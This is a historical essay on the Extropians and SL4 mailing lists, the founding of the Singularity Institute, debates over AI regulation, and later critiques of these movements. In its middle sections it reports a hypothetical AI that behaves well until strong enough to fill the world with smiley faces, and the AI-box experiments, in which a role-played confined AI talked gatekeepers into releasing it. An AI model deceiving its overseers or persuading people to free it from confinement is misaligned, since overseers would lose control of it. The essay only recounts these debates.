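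Other subscribers did see a change, though. Mike Lorrey blamed the list's success at prediction, since many of its old subjects had become mainstream news or got stuck in present-day politics. Ben Goertzel, who had let his subscription lapse in the 1990s and since returned, recommended that a core group keep up excellent threads and ignore the rest, but said he had work to do and would not do it himself. John Marlow had once asked people privately whether there was a more focused transhumanist list, and they told him this one was the best there was. He had asked "some time ago", so it may have been before SL4 existed.

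### Cutting off arguments about race

In August 2001 the subscriber Spike Jones described what had happened when harsh arguments broke out on other lists he belonged to. Two people replied within about six minutes of each other and took opposite positions on moderation.

Sandberg thought that noise protected a list. People who cannot stand strong words leave the Extropians list, so an occasional fight there about guns or race soon passes. On a quiet list where everyone keeps to the topic, the first serious fight comes as a shock. Key members may leave, and the list may die. Something like this had nearly ended Omega, a Swedish transhumanist list. He added that much depends on how committed members are, because committed people will hold back from attacking each other in order to save the list.

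Yudkowsky wrote that if racism or sexism came up on any list he moderated, he would "*bzzt* it instantly", and that would solve the problem. He saluted the people who fight racism, but wrote that "Not every issue needs to be discussed in every place" and that there were other lists for this one.

This partly answers Sandberg's worry. The quiet list he describes is fragile because nobody stops the first fight, and Yudkowsky proposed to stop it at the first message. But that approach relies on one person's judgement of which subjects are off topic.

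Greg Burch, by then the Extropy Institute's vice-president, doubted that anyone could draw that line for transhumanists. He wrote that they wanted to change human nature, and "Race and sex are part of human nature", so they would have to discuss both. This is a good argument about the Extropians list, which covered every kind of human enhancement, but it is weaker for a list about minds far beyond the human, where members could go a long time without needing to discuss either subject.

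### Sandberg's count

Two months later Sandberg was less content with the noise. On October 5, 2001, he stayed silent on the Extropians list for a day and sorted every message by its relevance to extropianism or transhumanism. Sandberg (2001), in *META: List Focus*, reported the results the next morning:

| Kind of message | Number | Share of the 117 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly extropian, in line with the principles | 9 | 7.7% |
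| Somewhat related, such as new technology, science and treatments for motion sickness | 22 | 18.8% |
| Everything else, mainly politics, terrorism, religion, semantics, technical details and banter | 83 | 70.9% |

The three groups add up to 114, so three messages are missing. Sandberg also gave the last share as 70.1 per cent, which would fit 82 messages. These slips do not affect the 7.7 per cent figure.

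The choice of day matters more, because the day fell less than four weeks after the attacks of September 11. Sandberg acknowledged that the count might have been biased by the world situation, by his own silence, since he was a prolific poster, and by his own judgement of what was extropian. It was also Robert Bradbury's birthday, and some of the messages were congratulations, which Bradbury did not think should count as noise.

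Sandberg objected that practically all the political messages expressed traditional views found on any other list, without applying extropian ideas to them. He did not object to politics as such. He said that from the emails alone, he would have taken the list for a social forum for employees of a big technology company such as IBM. He called it "a small extropians list embedded in a big noisy forum" and concluded that it was no longer the best place to develop new extropian ideas. He also worried that many of the most extropian messages were reposts from elsewhere, and that one of the best was by Jaron Lanier, a leading critic of the movement.

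This is compatible with what he had written in August. Noise may well help a list survive, and it can survive for years while its members discuss topics other than its intended subject.

Mark Walker defended the list as it was. He subscribed to three other transhumanist lists, and was fairly sure that together they had not carried 31 messages of any kind that day, let alone 31 relevant ones. He wondered whether the socialising kept the Extropians list alive. If Walker was right, the Extropians list still produced more relevant discussion than the three smaller lists, even though it was mostly off topic by Sandberg's figures. Walker did not name the three, so it is unclear whether SL4 was among them.

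Walker agreed with Sandberg's numbers but observed that many members were unenthusiastic about moderators, and nobody in the exchange asked for a strict one. Walker suggested that people rate their own messages from 0 to 10 for extropian content and put the score in the subject line. News that Bill Gates had given the Extropians ten billion dollars would be an E10, and a discussion of how many guns Charlton Heston owned would be an E0.

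Bradbury had stopped taking the list by email at least a year earlier and mostly read it on the web. He wanted one extra list for socialising and another for news. The web forum he used already had a rating system, but he could not get it to work. Jones, who admitted to being one of the worst offenders, offered a week without politics or wisecracks. Sandberg wanted to keep the wisecracks and ban only political discussion that was not extropian.

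SL4 had a simpler arrangement, with one subject and someone authorized to keep discussion to it. Sandberg's count covers only the Extropians list, so it does not show how well this worked.

### Whether SL4 left libertarianism behind

Discussion of libertarian politics was also moving to separate lists. Days before Sandberg's count, Russell Whitaker (2001), in *'exi-liberty' list created*, invited the Extropians to a new list for "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings", where most of the recent talk was about buying guns and training with them. An older list, exi-freedom, had existed for a couple of years, but its owner struck Whitaker as a Republican. SL4's founder also had libertarian sympathies. In December 1999, two months before SL4 began, Yudkowsky (1999) signed off *Our place in history* with "Voting for Libertarians" beside "Heading for Singularity", though this is little evidence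 of what SL4 would discuss.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, thought the list did have a politics. In May 2003 he told SL4 that society had three choices about AI: prohibit it, as Bill Joy wanted; regulate it, as Hibbard himself wanted; or allow it without regulation, which he described as "advocated by the SIAI [Singularity Institute] and most members of the SL4 mailing list". He was arguing against these people and had not polled them, so "most" is an impression. He had some basis for it, since he had watched list members react to testimony about AI before a congressional committee.

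In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued for regulation on the grounds that wealthy organisations would own the largest AIs and give them their own values, profit for companies and military power for governments. He thought only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could force these owners to protect everyone else. He objected to Yudkowsky's expectation that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

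In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) objected that Hibbard was wrong about how AI works, rather than making the libertarian argument that the state should not interfere. Hibbard's plan depended on AIs improving gradually and at roughly the same rate everywhere, and on officials being able to tell from a design whether it was safe. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, in which one AI rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence, and he thought that almost nobody would understand how to give it a sound morality. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident."

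Goertzel, who took part in the discussion, thought the main disagreement was over the speed of the takeoff, and Hibbard largely agreed. Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the Singularity to follow years or decades later, which would give the public time to react. He granted that if the Singularity happened too fast for governments to act, regulation would come too late.

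Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said every previous supporter of regulation had failed to do this. Hibbard proposed a rule for any machine that could learn and that ran above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations a second. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Inspectors would review the designs, and powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that had no certificate.

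Yudkowsky replied that an AI could satisfy this rule with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to behave well until it was strong enough to replace people with smiling dolls. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent machine would learn what human happiness consists of, including family, freedom and meaningful work. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. Hibbard was assuming that the machine would care about what lies behind the voice, which Yudkowsky doubted.

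The argument on SL4 was mostly about machines and depended little on whether taxation is theft. But the distrust of government remained. Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy", and he thought Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He had no more faith in companies, and regarded anyone who tried to build an AI to pursue profit as a threat to the world. Max More, by contrast, had trusted private owners to look after the air and the oceans. Yudkowsky was even willing to leave some AI to "ordinary politics", provided it could not rapidly improve itself.

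This did not sound like libertarianism at all to Hibbard. The institute's contempt for the democratic process reminded him of debating Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

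## People on both lists, and where the discussion went, 2000 to 2026

The Singularity Institute, whose plans Hibbard attacked on SL4, grew out of the earlier lists. On September 1, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how the Extropy Institute, the Foresight Institute and similar groups had begun, including who founded them, where the first money came from and what the volunteers did. He wrote that the subscribers could surely guess why he was asking, but asked them not to "take this as a promise or anything".

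Members of Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list first heard of "The Plan to Singularity" on September 17, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On January 1, 2000, he posted the first full version to that list, the Extropians list and the transhuman list. In it, he called the plan the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity and wrote that he intended to spend his life making it real.

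Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins) founded the institute that July. Timelines gives the date as July 27. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, gives July 22 and leaves Stoeckel out. It places the founding in Atlanta and adds that Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky had met on the Extropians list, where both had been active for several years.

Two months later, Goertzel wrote that discussions on the Singularitarian list had led to the institute and to a company that made many computers on the internet act as one machine. The company was almost certainly Vastmind. Aaron Davidson, one of its founders, said in a message published by the Foresight Institute that he and David Gobel had started it after discussions on both the Extropians and the Singularitarian lists. Goertzel's claim about the institute is harder to check because the Singularitarian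 list's messages were private. The claim is plausible, since Yudkowsky had set up that list to turn talk into projects, but two of the institute's founders already knew each other from the Extropians list.

The institute soon had to explain its purpose to the Extropians. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More asked whether it meant to do research on the Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins, writing as the institute's director, added that the futurist John Smart was already handling publicity, studies and eventual conferences.

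The founders also raised money through the lists. Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told the Extropians that their donations were now tax-deductible. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a Singularity Institute newsletter sent to SL4, asked for major donors to match a $10,000 grant for Yudkowsky's work.

### Who was on both lists

Gordon Worley, who wrote the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, found the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably through the technology news site Slashdot, and then joined SL4. He remembers Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Ben Goertzel, Max More, Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute as the big names from that time, but writes, "I'm not sure who was on the list and who wasn't."

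Goertzel's membership of both lists is the easiest to confirm. He was back on the Extropians list by 2001 and took part in SL4's debate with Hibbard in 2003. He was later the institute's director of research, from 2007 to 2010, and led its part in OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. Wei Dai also belonged to both lists. Former members remember several interesting exchanges between him and Yudkowsky on SL4. Dai's own copy of SL4's messages goes back to 2002, so he had probably joined by then.

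Finney and Hanson certainly posted to the Extropians list, where they argued about Vinge's Singularity in 1998, but Worley's uncertain memory is weak evidence that either was on SL4. Finney's connection with the Extropians lasted until his death in August 2014. Max More announced to the Extropians list that doctors had declared Finney dead and that his body was being frozen. Corallo (2014) sent Bitcoin's developers a link to the list's archive in *RIP Hal Finney*.

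Michael Anissimov was more clearly on SL4 than on the Extropians list. Worley, who later moved into Anissimov's group house in California, calls him an "SL4 longtimer". Anissimov became the institute's advocacy director in 2004 and left in January 2013. Atkins posted often to the Extropians list and, as a director of the institute, almost certainly followed SL4 too. Samantha Atkins, who joined the argument with Hibbard, is a different person.

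David McFadzean, who took over running the Extropians list in 1996, participated in one of Yudkowsky's best-known experiments, in which Yudkowsky pretended to be an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to let the AI out. Nathan Russell, the first gatekeeper, released it in March 2002, and McFadzean did the same that July. Justin Corwin, an SL4 member, ran similar experiments and reported them to the list with part of a transcript.

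Lists of famous Extropians don't reliably show who posted to the mailing list. Many websites repeat one from Wikipedia that includes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel had described both men in 2000 as well-known names behind the movement, which is a looser connection than subscribing to its mailing list.

### Smiling faces, again

In June 2006 Yudkowsky and Hibbard resumed their argument about AI and human happiness on four mailing lists. They addressed their messages to SL4 and copied in extropy-chat, as the Extropians list was now called; wta-talk, the list of the World Transhumanist Association; and a list on artificial general intelligence. Hibbard's recent posts to extropy-chat had bounced, so he asked someone to forward his message there, evidently expecting some of his readers to be on both SL4 and extropy-chat. But if all four lists had had the same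 members, neither man would have needed to copy in the others.

The quarrel began with a draft chapter in which Yudkowsky quoted a 2001 paper by Hibbard. The paper contained an early form of the plan Hibbard had defended on SL4, in which simple machines would learn to recognise human happiness and engineers would hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky repeated his earlier objection, replacing the mannequins with a galaxy full of tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

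Yudkowsky compared the plan to a story about the US Army training a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks in photographs. In the usual version, which may be a legend, the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the photographs with tanks happened to be taken on cloudy days.

Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He also thought that a superintelligence would recognise people better than any human can, and would "certainly not be fooled" by a molecular smiley face.

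Yudkowsky answered that the problem was general, and that anyone could claim that some unspecified algorithm would avoid it. The AI would not be making a mistake by its own standards. It "*is* the code", he wrote, so it would not review its instructions and reject them if they led to something the programmers had not meant. While the AI was weak, it could not cover a galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody would have the chance to teach it that smiley faces did not count. Once it was strong enough to make them, human disapproval would weigh very little against so many artificial smiles.

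Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was confusing two kinds of failure. If this sort of training could not produce intelligence, he said, Yudkowsky should argue that. If it could produce intelligence but not friendliness, Yudkowsky should test the best version of the plan. Hibbard now rejected the hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that the machine keep learning who is human and what makes humans happy, and that the people it currently recognised as human correct it.

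He then listed what a fair test would assume. The machine would recognise people and their emotions as well as any human does, and would model what makes each of them happy in the long run. It would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. It would average happiness across people, so that it gained nothing just by changing their number, and would give more weight to misery than to joy.

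Hibbard was right that refuting his 2001 plan did not refute every later one. His new conditions close some loopholes, but they describe what the finished machine should value, and Yudkowsky's objection was about how training could instil those values. The 2004 plan also seems open to a version of the same objection. If the people the machine recognises decide who counts as human, a powerful machine could start recognising things that agree with it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two plans, but he offered to add a footnote to his chapter with a link to Hibbard's reply. He said he would not want anyone to present his own *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) as his current view either.

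### How SL4 ran down

Worley remembers SL4 starting to "die down after a couple years", around the time its members began meeting in the chat room. The room was fun but took up a lot of time. It "went out with a whimper" after Yudkowsky stopped coming.

By then Yudkowsky wanted collaborators more than discussion. In April 2003 he wrote on SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. He had been trying to teach the list's members Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Worley recalls reasoning so badly in one exchange that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the theorem in response. According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky largely stopped posting on SL4 after these lessons failed.

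Yudkowsky found a larger audience on blogs. Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. Two years later they held a long debate there about how fast an AI could improve itself, a subject they had argued about on the Extropians list in 1998. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from Overcoming Bias to start LessWrong, and some of its first users came from SL4.

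On March 13, 2011, a writer known as Gwern proposed on SL4 that the list should formally close. The few replies were mixed. He then compared several sites and found that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active as SL4. He promised to stay for another month and then leave. When he left, he reported that only spam had arrived since his last message.

In *Online Community Aging*, published in October 2011, Kaufman graphed the number of messages per month on four shrinking mailing lists, including SL4. One of the others was for Boston contra dancers and another was for people interested in diversity among Python programmers. Kaufman thought such communities were "only kind of" dead, because messages still reach the inboxes of people who have stopped reading, and an interesting one can restart the conversation. But he noted that people mostly post their interesting ideas elsewhere.

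Former members disagreed about what went wrong. One thought that having to subscribe put people off, and had commented on Overcoming Bias instead to reach more readers. Gwern had found repetition and the lack of links and moderation to be bigger problems. Another person remembered SL4's moderation as so strict that LessWrong seemed welcoming by comparison, but someone else replied that the discussion on SL4 had been significantly worse.

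The complaint about too little moderation is odd because Yudkowsky set up SL4 as a moderated list. Perhaps the moderators became less active, or readers used to LessWrong missed its voting system, which hides bad comments. It probably mattered more that Yudkowsky turned his attention elsewhere, because discussion of the subject and many of the readers followed him. Worley may date the decline too early. Another former member remembered plenty of good discussion until Overcoming Bias began, and Yudkowsky was still sending drafts to SL4 in the summer of 2006.

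### The Extropians after their institute

The Extropy Institute closed in the same year. Its board decided that the institute had essentially completed its mission, but the mailing list continued.

The old list ran into technical trouble and started again on a new platform as extropy-chat, though people who find its archive sometimes assume that it faded away around 2003. Adrian Tymes, who had urged Yudkowsky to publish his AI notes in 2001 and was there for the move, explained this on LessWrong. He suggested comparing the names on both lists to confirm that most of the regulars had moved too. He thinks the mood has changed, partly because some of the predictions have started to come true and subscribers now have early examples of the self-improving AI they once discussed as a hypothetical.

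Boyd Kane used Anthropic's AI model Claude to build the best tool for reading the archives, which was online by March 2026. He announced it in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The first version covered the 130,000 messages of the old list. Readers could browse them by thread, author or subject, look up forgotten jargon, and use a map that placed messages on similar topics close together. After Tymes's correction, Kane added the later messages from extropy-chat, which make up almost half of the new total of 256,000.

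The SL4 archive has had less attention. In 2011 Gwern doubted that Yudkowsky would pay for the sl4.org address indefinitely, and expected the site to disappear by 2030. Dai offered to put both lists on Google Groups if anyone could send him the original mailbox files. He had asked Yudkowsky for the SL4 files a few years earlier and got no answer. Dai's website now has copies of both archives, but reading SL4 from start to finish is still awkward. In *SL4 in more legible format*, Ngo (2021) offered to pay for a readable version. A volunteer joined all the messages into a single 128-megabyte file, which crashed Firefox.

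### Does everything come from one mailing list?

The journalist Jon Evans made the boldest claim about the Extropians list in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (2022). He wrote that a "teenage supergenius" joined a mailing list in the nineties, and that this led to effective altruism (the movement to do good as efficiently as possible), the AI risk movement, "bizarre cults" and Bitcoin. *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023) collected and updated his seven chapters. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), by a former administrator of the list, argues similarly that Bitcoin, rationalism and prediction markets share a "lineage" and are not separate inventions. The administrator also presents his own philosophy as the next step in that lineage, so he has a stake in the argument.

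The discussion continued most clearly in the debate on AI risk and among the rationalists, as people around LessWrong call themselves. The Singularity Institute's founders met on the Extropians list, and Yudkowsky then started SL4 and LessWrong. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) describes reading the old messages and being constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk the Extropians had already covered in 1996.

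The claim is weaker for Bitcoin. Finney, Dai and Nick Szabo all posted to the Extropians list, and Tabarrok calls them the likely candidates for Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. But all three were also involved with the Cypherpunks, whose main subject was cryptography. When Corallo told Bitcoin's developers that Finney had died, he thanked Finney for his work for "the cypherpunk community". Bitcoin could have come from the Cypherpunks without the Extropians, though the Extropians' interest in private money probably helped.

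The movements did not all have the same origin, and effective altruism is the clearest exception. It had separate beginnings among Oxford philosophers and at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. In 2012 GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. The movements did largely merge, and Worley, who had been around since the Extropians, recalls effective altruism as a newcomer that "started to eat AI safety".

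### Old messages and new critics

In January 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, after hearing that someone was searching the archives for embarrassing material. While arguing in the email for putting things bluntly, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He repudiated the email, but many readers found the apology inadequate, partly because he left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Oxford University investigated, and Bostrom later reported that it had concluded he was not a racist and his apology was sincere.

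People had complained about the Extropians' influence long before this. In *superlative summary* (2007), on the critic Dale Carrico's blog, a transhumanist went through Carrico's objections one by one and agreed that libertarian ideologues were common among transhumanists and frustrating to deal with.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements share members and ideas, inherited some of the ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and trying to build one concentrates power and harms people who are already badly off. They would prefer engineers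 to build AI for specific, well-defined tasks.

Some Extropian writing supports them. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes More's prediction that parents would choose their children's genes, "no doubt eliminating deficiencies". In the 1993 interview that troubled Goertzel, the critic Mark Dery told Hans Moravec that he would not compare people at the bottom of society with failed reptiles, and Moravec answered, "But I would." Goertzel conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

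The usual reply is that More wanted parents to make these choices and opposed authoritarian control, whereas the eugenicists of the last century had governments sterilise people by force. The difference is important, but private choices can still rest on the belief that some lives are worth less. A second reply is that an argument about dangerous AI may be sound whatever else its early supporters believed. Gebru and Torres's account of who knew whom can be accurate whether or not Yudkowsky was right about the smiley faces.

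Their grouping also includes people who now want opposite things. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a debate on the future of AI among More, Vita-More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and others. Yudkowsky, who in 1996 had wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, while other participants worried more about the danger of not building it.
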